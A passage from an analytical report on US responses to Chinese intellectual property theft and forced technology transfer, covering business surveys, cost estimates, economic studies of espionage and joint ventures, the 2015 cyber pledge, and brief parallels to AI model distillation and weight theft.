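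The companies' lobbying at the time fits well with Cutler's recollection that businesses wanted the problem solved without strong action. In *Section 301 Investigation* (2017), the US-China Business Council (USCBC), which represents 200 American companies, told USTR that protecting intellectual property and leaving technology transfer to the market were top priorities for its members. Ten months later, with tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods proposed on top of the first round, USCBC (2018) asked USTR to drop every item on the list. It warned that if the United States acted alone, American companies would face retaliation and lose market share to other countries. However, importers also had reason to oppose the tariffs because they would have to pay them.

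### What the member surveys found

Surveys by business chambers let companies complain anonymously. In the American Chamber of Commerce in China's 2017 survey, which drew 462 responses, 43 per cent of companies said that less need to transfer technology would have at least a somewhat significant effect on their investment in China, the National Law Review reported. That figure measures how much companies minded the practice, but not how often it happened.

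In the US-China Business Council's 2017 survey, 19 per cent of companies reported being asked to transfer technology. Two-thirds of these said the request had come from a Chinese company, a third named the central government and a quarter named a local government, with some naming more than one source. An official may be behind a business partner's request, but the company receiving it often cannot tell.

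The average also hides large differences between industries, because some businesses, such as restaurant chains, have no technology that a ministry would want. The American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai surveyed 434 companies in 2018 and found that 21 per cent felt pressure to transfer technology. The figure was 44 per cent in aerospace and 41 per cent in chemicals.

Survey results conflict on whether the pressure to transfer technology later eased. In the US-China Business Council's surveys, the share of companies that had been asked to transfer technology fell from 19 per cent in 2017 to 5 per cent in 2019. In the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China's 2019 survey of 585 companies, 20 per cent felt compelled to transfer technology to keep their access to the market, twice the share of two years earlier. The American survey usually draws about 100 responses, so its fall represents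 only about 14 companies. The questions also differed, and a company may feel compelled to transfer technology without having been asked to.

USTR, however, still described its concerns about forced or pressured technology transfer as unresolved in 2025 "despite repeated, high-level bilateral commitments by China" (quoted in the National Law Review). Fewer American companies may have reported transfer requests because some had already handed over what the Chinese side wanted or had moved elsewhere. USTR argued in 2024 that its tariffs had reduced companies' exposure by encouraging them to shift production out of China.

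None of these surveys is a random sample. The respondents are chamber members who are still in China and chose to answer, so companies that left in disgust are missing and companies with a grievance are probably over-represented. The surveys also don't independently corroborate the Section 301 findings, because USTR cited them as evidence. They do show that a substantial minority of companies would report privately what almost none would say under their own names.

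### Why silence paid

A manufacturer that finds Chinese intruders in its network knows what it earns in China this quarter, but the loss from the theft is years away and may never come, since the thief still has to turn the files into a product customers will buy. Finance departments also discount distant losses. At 10 per cent a year, a loss of $100 million ten years from now is worth about $39 million today. The chief executive may also have retired by then.

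The harm from complaining comes sooner. Regulators in Beijing can delay a licence, state-owned customers can buy from someone else, and a Chinese court can halt sales, as one did to Micron after the company sued. At home, news of a theft may lower the share price and lead investors to sue. Hickton said he could not ask managers to "be patriotic at the expense of engendering a shareholder case".

Giving up the Chinese market doesn't necessarily protect the technology either. If a competitor with similar know-how accepts the terms a company refused, the company loses its Chinese sales and may still face a stronger Chinese rival a few years later.

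An example with invented numbers shows how this reasoning can leave everyone worse off. Ten American companies sell in China, and all of them are losing technology to theft. Any company that complains in public loses $30 million to retaliation. Each complaint also helps Washington act, which prevents $5 million of theft from each company, or $50 million in total. The ten companies together therefore gain $20 million from a complaint, but the one that makes it loses $25 million. The table gives one company's gain or loss, in millions of dollars, compared with what happens if all ten keep quiet.

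| What the other nine do | This company keeps quiet | This company complains |
|---|---|---|
| All keep quiet | 0 | −25 |
| All complain | +45 | +20 |

The company is $25 million better off keeping quiet, whatever the others do. Every company reasons the same way, so none complains or gains anything, although each would have been $20 million better off if all ten had complained.

This result depends on Beijing punishing every complainer equally hard, however many there are. China wanted foreign investment, and punishing ten large investors at once would have been expensive. If retaliation dropped to $4 million each when all ten complained together, a company would gain $46 million by joining the others and $45 million by staying silent, so it would do slightly better by complaining. McGregor's idea of a press conference with all 35 hacked companies relied on China retaliating less against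 each member of a large group. But a company that went first could not be sure that the others would follow, and they did not follow Google.

### Trading technology for market access

Companies often agreed to give up their technology. *Quid Pro Quo* (Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott, 2015) presents an economic model of such deals, in which a multinational hands over some of its technology in return for permission to sell in China.

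The model centers on technology capital, the economists' term for designs, inventions and know-how that a company can use in several countries at once. A carmaker pays to develop a design once and earns money from it everywhere it sells the car. When it decides whether to develop the design, it adds up the expected profits from all its markets. A country that demands a share of the technology reduces what the carmaker can earn there, so the demand works like a tax collected in know-how.

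When a small country imposes the tax, it barely affects anyone else. Suppose a car design costs $100 million to develop and would earn $80 million outside China and $30 million inside it (invented figures again). The carmaker goes ahead because it would earn $110 million in total. If a Chinese partner captures half of the Chinese profit, the total falls to $95 million and the carmaker doesn't develop the car. If the same demand had come instead from a country that accounted for $3 million of that profit, the carmaker would have lost $1.5 million and still gone ahead.

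In the model, companies accept the deal because the technology they share is supposed to stay in China. Prescott (2015), in *The Costs of Quid Pro Quo*, gives the example of Shanghai General Motors, a joint venture in which GM's partner SAIC shares the right to make certain cars in China but cannot sell them in the United States. The economists looked for this limit in patent records. When a Chinese and a foreign company jointly owned a Chinese patent, there was almost always either no matching patent abroad or one that named only the foreign partner. Patents owned by Chinese companies alone kept their owners' names abroad, so the difference seems to come from the deals.

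No one publishes how much technology companies transfer under these agreements, so the economists used investment flows to infer how large the transfers must have been for companies to invest as much in China as they did. They estimated that, by 2010, more than half of all the technology owned by Chinese companies had come from foreign ones, and that companies in advanced countries had built up about 5 per cent less knowledge than they would have without the policy. Both figures depend on the model's assumptions. Other economists have since looked for the effects of joint ventures in company and patent records.

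The model explains why a well-advised board would agree to share technology. GM sold more than 3 million vehicles in China in 2014, about twice as many as in Europe, and its Chinese joint ventures earned it roughly $2 billion a year in the mid-2010s. Its Chinese sales then fell by more than half between 2017 and 2024, and it wrote off billions of dollars on the business. But GM lost customers mostly to electric-car makers such as BYD, which had not been its partners, so the decline is poor evidence that sharing technology with its partner SAIC was a mistake.

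Kawasaki, the Japanese engineering group, licensed high-speed train technology for use in China in 2004. Within seven years it was threatening legal action because its former partner wanted to patent and sell similar trains abroad. Prescott concedes that some leakage of this kind is inevitable.

He also expected China to care more about protecting technology once it had more of its own. That has begun to happen. In July 2025 Beijing restricted exports of some of its battery-making technology.

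### Why the agencies held back

In the autumn of 2011, Alperovitch briefed half a dozen senior officials in the White House Situation Room on the intrusions he had found. They already seemed to know. When he asked why they were not doing more, they answered that the United States had "a multifaceted relationship with China", and that some of the companies China was stealing from also wanted to keep doing business there. Evan Medeiros, who worked on China at the National Security Council, told Sullivan and Schuknecht that the administration was also dealing with North Korea, Iran, the economy and climate change. It needed China's help with several of these. Medeiros denied that officials had ignored the theft, and pointed to the agreement on hacking that President Obama reached with Xi Jinping in 2015.

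The theft was tolerated even though it was known about. That same autumn, the American government's counter-intelligence office published a report in which it called Chinese actors the world's most active and persistent perpetrators of economic espionage.

Secrecy was a more serious obstacle. Investigators could see when Unit 61398 broke for lunch, and publishing such evidence risked showing the hackers how to hide. In February 2013 Mandiant, a private security company, released its own detailed evidence against the unit, so the US government had less left to keep secret. The Pittsburgh indictment followed 15 months later. It was the first that the United States had brought publicly against state-sponsored hackers for attacks on American companies, according to WNYC's *Charges Against Chinese Hackers Are Now Common. Why Don't They Deter Cyberattacks?* (2019). Between the two, Edward Snowden's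 leaks about American surveillance had given Beijing an easy retort. Washington had to argue that spying for national security is acceptable but stealing for a company's benefit is not, and China had little reason to accept that distinction.

The agencies also said they lacked evidence they could use in public. When China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, it promised to stop making technology transfer a condition of market access. To prove a breach, the United States would have needed documents or a company willing to testify. Wessel said the government could have brought WTO cases, sanctions or prosecutions if a company had let it. Prescott adds that the negotiations are secret, and that companies must keep quiet about them as a condition of entry.

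This explanation holds for oral pressure but not for written rules. The United States has brought two WTO complaints against China's intellectual property rules, in 2007 and 2018, and both concerned published laws. The 2018 complaint challenged licensing regulations that had been in force since January 2002. The United States left them unchallenged for 16 years, though it later described them as a clear violation. No company had to testify about what they contained, and China amended them within a year of the complaint, when it was also under pressure from tariffs.

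The Defense Department gave commercial theft much lower priority than terrorism and Russia. Robert Spalding, an Air Force general who specialised in China, said that he had given it little thought until the autumn of 2014, when he read a classified briefing on how the Chinese government had stolen product designs from almost a dozen high-tech companies, a couple of which had nearly gone out of business. He took the problem to the Commerce, Treasury and State departments and to USTR, where officials usually agreed that it was very bad but said that it was another agency's responsibility. Spalding believes that the government acted ten years too late. He may be right, but nobody can test whether an earlier response would have stopped the theft or only started the trade war sooner.

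### Fear, bargain or neglect

Witnesses explain the companies' public silence differently, and some give two explanations. Asked why companies complained in private and blocked action in public, McGregor said that they "were afraid of China" and immediately added that their incentives were to make money. These explanations are compatible, because a company can fear China for the profits it could lose there.

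Joint ventures are best explained as a calculated bargain. Companies negotiated the terms with legal advice and kept accepting them for decades. They told surveyors they would invest more if the terms were lighter, much as businesses say about taxes. Their choice was not entirely free, because only the Chinese government could open the market, but companies that later regretted the bargain had usually known what they were giving up.

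Hacking is different, because the intruder gives nothing in exchange. Fear of retaliation better explains why companies kept quiet about it. If so, the companies willing to complain should be those with little left to lose in China. The court cases mostly fit this pattern, though they cover only a handful of companies. American Superconductor sued Sinovel only after Sinovel had stopped taking its deliveries. SolarWorld was already fighting Chinese competitors over import prices. DuPont, which had a large business in China, sued Liew in 2011 but not Pangang. Micron is an exception, because it sued while it still had a great deal to sell in China.

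It is much less clear how often Beijing punished companies for complaining about theft. If the threat kept nearly everyone quiet, there would be few punishments to find. Executives may also have overestimated the danger.

Neglect explains little about the company that had been tracking the Google hackers for months, but it explains more about the US government. Diplomatic priorities and the need to protect sources were real reasons to move slowly against a hacking unit. They do not explain why four departments passed the same problem along, or why nobody challenged a published regulation until 2018. The officials who blamed corporate silence were partly right, but it was also a convenient excuse.

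### The same incentive in AI

An AI developer that suspects a customer of training a rival model on its outputs faces a similar temptation, because the customer pays for every answer. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this to its Claude models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. In October, the company's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new defences had sharply reduced how much data distillers could harvest.

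Anthropic said that it had given up a meaningful amount of revenue by turning away distillers' paid traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens, the fragments of words by which developers charge for their models. It added that incentives in the industry mostly favour doing nothing, since defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, carried these remarks.

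The report gives no dollar figure. At an assumed average price of $10 per million tokens, a few trillion tokens would bring in tens of millions of dollars. A sales team would notice that much revenue, but it would be small compared with what a frontier developer spends on training.

A developer that refuses distillers' money also faces the problem manufacturers had, that a competitor may accept it. Anthropic warned that if other developers and resellers did not build defences too, distillers would move to less protected models, and one company's efforts could fail. The developer that turned them away would then have lost the sales without preventing the copying.

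Unlike the manufacturers hacked in 2010, the AI company Anthropic named the laboratories it accused. It does not offer Claude commercially in China, so it had no Chinese sales for Beijing to threaten. It also stood to gain, because such accusations support its case for tighter export controls on chips. Its openness when it had no Chinese sales at risk is some further evidence that the manufacturers kept quiet to protect theirs.

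Anthropic's account of turning down tainted revenue calls for the same caution as the executives' recollections, because it flatters a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public. No one has shown that a developer knowingly kept a distiller as a customer for the money. A developer that did so would have good reason not to disclose it, and an outsider looking at its accounts would see only a large paying customer.

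## Cost estimates and statistical studies

Companies that kept a theft quiet seldom published their losses, so any national total has to be estimated from other data. American politicians most often quote a total of $225 billion to $600 billion a year. This range comes from the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, an independent panel led by Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, and Jon Huntsman, a former ambassador to China. The IP Commission (2017) published it in an update to its 2013 report. Most of the estimated loss depends on an assumption about trade secrets, and the estimate does not give a separate figure for losses to China.

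### Where the $600 billion comes from

The commission added up three kinds of loss, shown here in billions of dollars a year. It calculated two of them as percentages of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces in a year, then about $18 trillion.

| Loss | Low | High | How the commission calculated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit and pirated goods | 29 | 41 | One-fifth of $143 billion to $203 billion in fake goods |
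| Pirated software | 18 | 18 | 0.1 per cent of GDP |
| Stolen trade secrets | 180 | 540 | 1 to 3 per cent of GDP |
| Total | 227 | 599 | |

Trade secret theft makes up 79 per cent of the commission's low estimate and 90 per cent of its high one. The commission left out patent infringement because it found no reliable data on it.

The smaller items have flaws too. The commission assumed that one fake in five replaced a genuine sale, while admitting that the true share was unknowable, but it applied no such discount to pirated software. It also counted some goods twice, because it added fakes entering the United States to fakes of American products sold worldwide, including in the United States. Correcting these mistakes would hardly change the total, but lowering the assumed cost of trade secret theft from 1 per cent of GDP to 0.1 per cent would cut the low estimate from $227 billion to $65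 billion.

That percentage comes from a 2014 study by the accounting firm PwC and CREATe, a non-profit group that helps companies protect their secrets. CREATe's chief executive submitted the study to the Senate in *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft* (Passman 2014). PwC and CREATe had no usable data on stolen secrets, so they looked at the size of other hidden or illegal activities. Fraud by employees came to 5 per cent of world GDP, illicit money flows to 3.7 per cent of the GDP of the developing countries they left, and unpaid American taxes to 3.25 per cent of US GDP. Corruption came to 2.9 per cent, black markets to 2.5 per cent, illegal drugs to 1.4 per cent and pirated software to 0.1 per cent. They also used American spending on research and development (R&D), at 2.7 per cent, as a proxy for the value of the secrets. They thought most of these figures lay between 1 and 3 per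 cent, and concluded that trade secret theft probably did too.

Ciuriak and Ptashkina (2021), in *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft*, point out that only four of the eight figures are in that range. They see no similarity between trade secret theft and the other activities except that all are illegal. They also object that, on these numbers, thieves would take more secrets each year than companies develop. This last objection is weaker than it sounds, because a secret can be worth much more than the research behind it cost. The objection about similarity is very hard to answer, because choosing other crimes would have given a different percentage without revealing anything new about trade secrets.

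PwC and CREATe made fairly modest claims for their national figure, offering it "as a guide to policy creation, industry awareness and advocacy", and it was later used for all three.

### How the total came to be blamed on China

The trade secret estimate would cover theft by anyone, whether a salesman in Ohio who takes a customer list to a local competitor or a hacking unit in Shanghai. The commission did call China the world's principal infringer, and reported that China and Hong Kong accounted for 87 per cent of the counterfeit goods seized on their way into the United States. But those seizures were worth only $1.35 billion in 2015, and they consisted of physical goods, so they don't include stolen source code.

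In August 2017 Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, wrote in the Financial Times that theft cost American businesses as much as $600 billion a year and called China the main culprit because of its 87 per cent share of seizures, according to the summary in *American Genius is under Attack from China* (American Institute in Taiwan, 2017).

The commission also restated its own figure. In March 2018, while the Trump administration was deciding how to respond to the Section 301 findings, the IP Commission's *The Theft of Up to $600 Billion of American IP Annually* (2018) put the top of the range in its title. By May, the IP Commission (2018) was telling trade officials that the loss "likely reaches $600 billion annually" and comparing it with the $375 billion trade deficit with China. Fifteen months earlier, the commission had presented $600 billion as the upper limit on losses to theft by all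 parties, not just China.

Mark Cohen, a former American intellectual property attaché in Beijing, traced this history in China IPR's *The 600 Billion Dollar China IP Echo Chamber* (2019). He found that Washington had quoted a loss of $200 billion to $250 billion a year since the early 2000s, often along with 750,000 lost jobs. That figure had come from shaky estimates of how much of world trade was counterfeit, and possibly from a 1993 magazine article. Cohen admits that he cited the $250 billion himself while in Beijing, to argue for a higher diplomatic rank. Even Cohen quoted the commission as attributing the commission's whole range to "Chinese theft", although its 2017 summary and totals do not describe the range that way.

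Cohen still thinks the statistics point to a real injury that is hard to calculate. He is probably right about the injury, but the number doesn't measure it, because the number stayed about the same for 15 years while its definition changed from fake handbags to hacked trade secrets.

Ciuriak and Ptashkina offer a much lower estimate. They compare trade secrets with goods in a shop, because the owners of both spend on security according to what they could lose. American retailers lose about 1.62 per cent of their stock to shoplifting, dishonest employees and similar causes. Applying this rate to the $128.75 billion that foreigners paid to use American intellectual property in 2019 puts American losses to all foreign countries at about $2 billion a year.

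This estimate is also a proxy, and it is probably too low. It starts from what American companies license, so it leaves out technology they refuse to license, such as DuPont's pigment process. In the American Superconductor case, the judge put the loss from a single theft at more than $550 million, over a quarter of the estimated annual total. Still, more than 300 thefts of that size would have to occur every year to reach the IP Commission's low figure for trade secrets.

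### Asking the companies

The US International Trade Commission (USITC), a federal agency, asked companies more directly what they had lost. For USITC's *China* (2011), it sent a questionnaire to 5,051 American firms in industries that rely heavily on intellectual property, then used the answers to estimate losses across those industries. It concluded that infringement in China had cost American firms doing business there $48.2 billion in lost sales, royalties and licence fees in 2009. Because many firms could not calculate their losses, the range around this estimate is very wide, from $14.2 billion to $90.5 billion, even at a confidence level of only 80 per cent.

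About half of the total, $23.7 billion, came from copyright infringement, largely of films, music and software. Trademark infringement accounted for $6.1 billion, patent infringement for $1.3 billion and trade secret theft for $1.1 billion. The remaining $16 billion was not assigned to any type. Even if all of it came from trade secret theft, that category would total $17.1 billion, less than a tenth of the IP Commission's low figure.

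The two estimates cover different years, and USITC counted only infringement in China. Its survey also left out firms that did no business there, though hackers could steal from them just as easily. The survey's biggest gap is theft that nobody noticed. But if China caused half of the $180 billion in the IP Commission's low estimate, the surveyed firms would have had to overlook about 99 per cent of their losses. That is just possible, because a company may notice a cheaper competitor without realising that the competitor has its files, but it is a lot to assume without evidence.

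USITC's job estimates depend heavily on one assumption about the labor market. The agency simulated what would happen if China protected intellectual property as well as the United States does. If wages stayed fixed and employers could hire unemployed people, the United States would gain 2.1 million jobs and $185.2 billion in economic welfare. If wages adjusted and total employment stayed the same, the welfare gain would be $6.7 billion, and there would by definition be no gain in jobs.

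The $48.2 billion figure is the best of these estimates for losses that companies can see, because it at least started with firms that had suffered them. However, it is old, and it is a poor guide to losses from espionage.

### What East Germany gained from its spies

A victim's loss can also differ greatly from the thief's gain. The owner of a stolen design still has the design, and loses money only if the thief can use it to take sales or drive down prices. Economists therefore need to study the country that stole the technology to find out whether theft helps it catch up.

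East Germany left unusually good records for studying the economic effects of industrial espionage. Between 1970 and 1989, its foreign intelligence service used a database called SIRA to log the information that agents sent from abroad, according to BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage*. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) matched these records to industries and compared them with changes in total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and machinery. If espionage raised productivity, the gap with West Germany should have narrowed more in industries that received more information.

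According to ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022), an increase in East German espionage of one standard deviation, a measure of the typical variation in the data, cut the productivity gap with West Germany by 7.3 percentage points. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. An East German industry that was half as productive as its western counterpart, for example, would have been about 43 per cent as productive without espionage.

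A relatively small number of high-quality items produced most of the benefit, which is a good reason not to judge espionage by the number of files or cases. The gains were particularly large in industries already closer to West Germany's level, presumably because their engineers could understand what they received.

The main weakness of this kind of study is that spies choose their targets. If the service concentrated on industries the government was already favouring with money and talented people, some of the improvement would have happened anyway, but the true effect could be larger than the estimate if the service concentrated on industries in trouble.

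Stolen technology also crowded out East Germany's own R&D, according to an earlier draft of the research described in The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017). In an interview quoted by OODA Loop, Meyersson called espionage "a way to keep up" but not a way to become a world leader. East Germany's attempt to make advanced memory chips supports his view. Spying had helped the country copy a 1960s IBM mainframe, but the chips required far more than its agents could supply.

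Ciuriak and Ptashkina, who used the earlier draft, treat the German result as an upper limit on what espionage can achieve, because East Germany had capable engineers and a long industrial tradition but lagged behind a neighbour with the same language. Calling it an upper limit seems too strong. East Germany had trouble buying western machinery, while Chinese companies could buy the machines and hire the people who ran them, so a stolen document may have been more useful in China. On the other hand, China had so many legal ways to learn that it needed theft less. The German figure shows that industrial espionage can have a large effect on productivity, but multiplying it by China's GDP would not give a reliable estimate of China's gains.

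East Germany's gain is also not a measure of West Germany's loss. The two countries competed very little, so West German firms may have lost almost nothing. Even so, Ciuriak and Ptashkina report that a 2018 estimate that hacking costs the European Union up to €60 billion in lost growth relies heavily on the German study.

### What Chinese carmakers learned from their partners

The best comparable evidence from China concerns joint ventures rather than theft. Foreign carmakers accepted these ventures as a condition of selling there. In *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2025) asked whether Chinese carmakers with a foreign partner learned more than those without one.

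Simply comparing the two groups would be misleading, because foreign companies may have picked the best Chinese partners. The economists instead compared each car's relative strengths. BMW's joint venture with Brilliance made cars with strong engines, while Toyota's venture with FAW made fuel-efficient cars. If the Chinese partners were learning, Brilliance's own models should have had relatively good engines and FAW's own models relatively good fuel economy, whatever their overall quality.

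*Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrades* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2023), an earlier draft, uses breakdown rates and drivers' ratings for nearly every car model made in China from 2001 to 2014. Chinese partners picked up the particular strengths of their foreign partners. For ventures formed after 2000, the resemblance appeared only after the partnership began, which makes it unlikely that companies had simply chosen partners like themselves.

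Having a foreign partner accounted for only 8.3 per cent of the quality improvement in the affiliated companies' own models. Over the same period, breakdown rates for Chinese companies' cars fell by more than 75 per cent. The study classed BYD, which became the foreign carmakers' most formidable Chinese competitor, as having no foreign partner.

Most of the knowledge seems to have spread through workers changing jobs and through shared suppliers. According to the 2023 draft, workers moving from joint ventures to their Chinese parent companies could explain up to 54 per cent of the learning, and shared suppliers up to 65 per cent. The two shares overlap, so they cannot be added. Formal patent transfers hardly mattered, since only 27 of the more than 10,000 in the Chinese car industry came from a joint venture.

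The 8.3 per cent measures only the advantage that companies with foreign partners had over other Chinese companies, which may also have learned from foreign companies by hiring their staff or using their suppliers. Jiang, Keller and colleagues, in *International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers*, studied joint ventures across Chinese industry and found that both the Chinese partners and other domestic firms gained. The gains at other firms grew after China joined the WTO and relaxed its joint-venture requirements.

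That helps explain why the car study found such a small effect, while Holmes and colleagues attributed more than half of Chinese companies' technology to foreign ones in their economic model. Their model was meant to count all the technology transferred under China's market-access policy, while the car study isolated the benefit of having a partner. But the car study used data on actual cars, and its result suggests that Chinese companies would have learned a good deal from foreign investment without any compulsion. The study did not measure what the arrangement cost the foreign carmakers.

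### Why stolen designs are hard to use

Several political scientists think that fears of Chinese espionage neglect the difficulty of using stolen information. Jon Lindsay and Tai Ming Cheung (2015), in *From Exploitation to Innovation*, divide the process into acquiring information, absorbing it and applying it. A hacker completes only the first step. Someone then has to find the useful files among thousands, translate them, give them to the right engineers and turn them into a product that works and sells. Much of what those engineers need is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and can't fully write down, such as how a furnace behaves when a batch is about to fail.

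In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) argue that this obstacle has grown as technology has become more complex. They compare two attempts to match a leading military power. Before the First World War, Germany needed only a few years to build battleships comparable to Britain's Dreadnought. China had much more difficulty building stealth fighters, although hackers had stolen American aircraft data and Chinese engineers could draw on global suppliers. Its early J-20 fighters flew with Russian engines. The C919 airliner similarly entered service with imported engines in 2023, five years after the arrest of Xu Yanjun, who had tried to obtain GE's methods for making fan blades.

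One objection to treating tacit knowledge as a major barrier is that China caught up in many other industries, where the same barrier should have held its companies back. They build high-speed trains, telecoms equipment and batteries that compete with any in the world, and by 2022 China had more than 80 per cent of the world's capacity at every main stage of making solar panels, according to the International Energy Agency.

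Chinese companies seldom had to rely on stolen files alone. The train makers had licences and learned from foreign partners. Solar companies bought production equipment abroad, and the founder of Suntech, an early leader, had trained at an Australian university. When theft was involved, companies usually got people as well as files, as in the DuPont and Motorola cases. Tacit knowledge, which is a serious obstacle for a hacker, is a much smaller one for a company that can hire the victim's staff.

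Catching up does not show that theft was responsible, either. Chinese solar companies also had subsidies, a huge manufacturing base and fierce competition at home. The car study could separate one channel of learning from the rest because it had detailed quality data for each model, and few other industries have comparable data.

### Does theft still matter?

James Lewis, a longtime technology analyst at CSIS, has argued that theft matters less as China develops more of its own technology. China's R&D spending rose from 1.5 per cent of GDP in 2011 to about 2.7 per cent in 2024, and its GDP grew greatly over the same period. A company that leads its field has little to copy. The modest effect of joint ventures on car quality is consistent with his view.

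The East German evidence partly contradicts Lewis, because the industries nearest the technological frontier gained most from espionage. As Chinese engineers improve, they need American secrets less but can make better use of those they get. Theft could therefore account for a shrinking share of China's progress while each successful theft does more damage to the victim. Lewis's argument is most convincing in industries where China already leads, such as batteries, and least convincing for jet engines and the most advanced chips.

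Victor Menaldo and Nicolas Wittstock (2021) argue more broadly, in *Does Technology Transfer from the US to China Harm American Firms, Workers, and Consumers?*, that countries catching up have always borrowed technology from the leaders, and that American companies profited from sharing theirs with China. GM and other companies certainly did profit, and even USITC, while estimating the cost of infringement, described American companies as having had "broad success in the China market".

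This argument defends joint ventures well, but it applies much less to a company that was hacked or lost an engineer's files. American Superconductor received no market access in exchange for its source code. Company profits also leave out costs to other people, such as the lost innovation in the model by Holmes and colleagues. Even if copying is historically normal, it can still be expensive for the country being copied.

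On balance, the sceptics are right that the largest loss figures are unfounded and that theft is a poor general explanation of China's rise. They have not shown that theft is harmless in particular industries, and the German results make that unlikely.

### What might carry over to AI

Stolen designs can be hard to put to use, but that would do little to protect model weights, because a thief could run a copied model without understanding how its developer trained it. The closest parallel among the court cases is Sinovel's use of stolen turbine software.

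A laboratory could not learn how to build the next model from stolen weights alone, because they don't contain the training data in usable form, the failed experiments or the reasons behind the engineers' choices. A laboratory that depended on stolen weights might end up like East Germany, keeping up only for as long as its spies did. The comparison has limits because, unlike a blueprint for a jet engine, a stolen model could help develop its successor by generating unlimited training examples or helping the thief's engineers write code.

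Training methods look more like the knowledge that spread through the car industry. They depend on experience, and people carry them from one employer to another, often legally. The German finding about industries near the frontier is also relevant, because a laboratory that already trains good models can understand a competitor's notes, so one important page might be more useful to it than Ding's 14,000 pages.

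These estimates and studies suggest a way to calculate the value of a stolen AI model, though none of them provides a figure. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model, and a rival that could have matched it in six months steals the weights. The value of the theft to the rival depends on what it gains from having the model six months earlier, not on what the developer spent. If the better model would earn the rival an extra $30 million a month, the theft is worth about $180 million to it, before the cost of running the model. The developer's loss could be smaller than that if the two companies sell to different customers, or larger if the rival gives the model away and prices collapse. Military uses would need a separate calculation.

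Economists would find it harder to repeat the car study for AI. They could follow researchers who move between American and Chinese laboratories and see whether the new employer's models gain the old employer's strengths. But laboratories also learn from published papers and from each other's outputs. They can also train a model to do well on the tests used to compare it, while carmakers had fewer ways to make their breakdown rates look better.

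## Before and after: agreements, prosecutions and company defences

American governments and companies tried several ways of reducing theft between 2010 and 2022. Google rebuilt its office network, Barack Obama obtained a promise from Xi Jinping, Donald Trump imposed tariffs and signed a trade agreement, and the Justice Department ran a campaign of prosecutions. Defenders of each measure tend to compare the years before it with the years after. These comparisons are hard to interpret because no one can observe how much theft would have occurred without the measure, and because hackers can change their methods once they know what investigators look for.

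### The 2015 pledge

In the summer of 2015, weeks before Xi's first state visit to Washington, the Obama administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that profited from hacking. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate, according to Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat*. On 25 September the two presidents announced an agreement. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) records that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The two governments also agreed to help with each other's investigations, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline.

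The pledge had large gaps. If a Chinese company hired its own hackers, that would not breach the pledge unless the government knew about it. The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for*, an Australian analysis, suggests that the word "knowingly" in the pledge may have encouraged Beijing to use hackers it could disown. The pledge did not cover an engineer who walked out with files. It also allowed spying for military purposes, although many technologies have both military and commercial uses. Neither side accepted inspections or penalties.

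### The fall in break-ins

The best public figures come from FireEye, an American security company that had bought Mandiant. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups that the company believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests. Its analysts found 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and May 2016, 182 of them at American organisations. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) puts the number of intrusions at more than 70 in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016.

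Accounts differ on when the decline began, partly because FireEye published a chart without monthly numbers. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) puts the peak in September 2013, while FireEye itself dates the decline to the middle of 2014. The timing matters because the Pittsburgh grand jury indicted the five Chinese officers in May 2014. If break-ins peaked in April 2014, the indictment came at the turning point, but if they peaked in September 2013, the decline began eight months before the indictment.

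FireEye's monthly figures count "active" compromises, so a break-in that lasted six months presumably appears in six monthly totals. Companies could therefore have lowered the count by finding intruders sooner, even if just as many got in. According to Mandiant's annual figures, the typical intruder went unnoticed for 229 days in 2013 and 146 days in 2015. Faster detection on that scale would cut active break-ins by roughly a third, far less than the 90 per cent drop that Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported.

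FireEye could see only part of the world's networks, mainly its customers', but had no commercial reason to invent a decline. Two months later it announced that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, which executives blamed on the drop in Chinese activity. The heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA also said in 2016 that they were seeing fewer attacks.

### Why they fell

The pledge can explain little of the drop. FireEye's monthly count had already fallen from 70 to about ten by the start of September 2015, before the presidents met, and it later fell to fewer than five. Daniel McWhorter, a FireEye executive, thought China could accept the agreement because it had already changed direction.

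American pressure as a whole is a more plausible explanation, because Mandiant's exposure of Unit 61398 and the Pittsburgh indictment came well before the pledge. But Xi also had his own reasons to rein in the army's hackers. He was running an anti-corruption drive, and some officers seem to have been hacking for private customers. According to the Pittsburgh indictment, one state-owned company hired Unit 61398 to build a "secret" database of corporate intelligence. James Lewis of CSIS told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping its promise because it wanted to modernise the army and reduce corruption.

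The army's reorganisation is a weaker explanation for the initial fall, because the Strategic Support Force it created dates from December 2015, after most of the decline. The reorganisation brought most military hackers into that force and, according to The Strategist, probably turned them away from commercial targets. The anti-corruption drive began early enough to have contributed.

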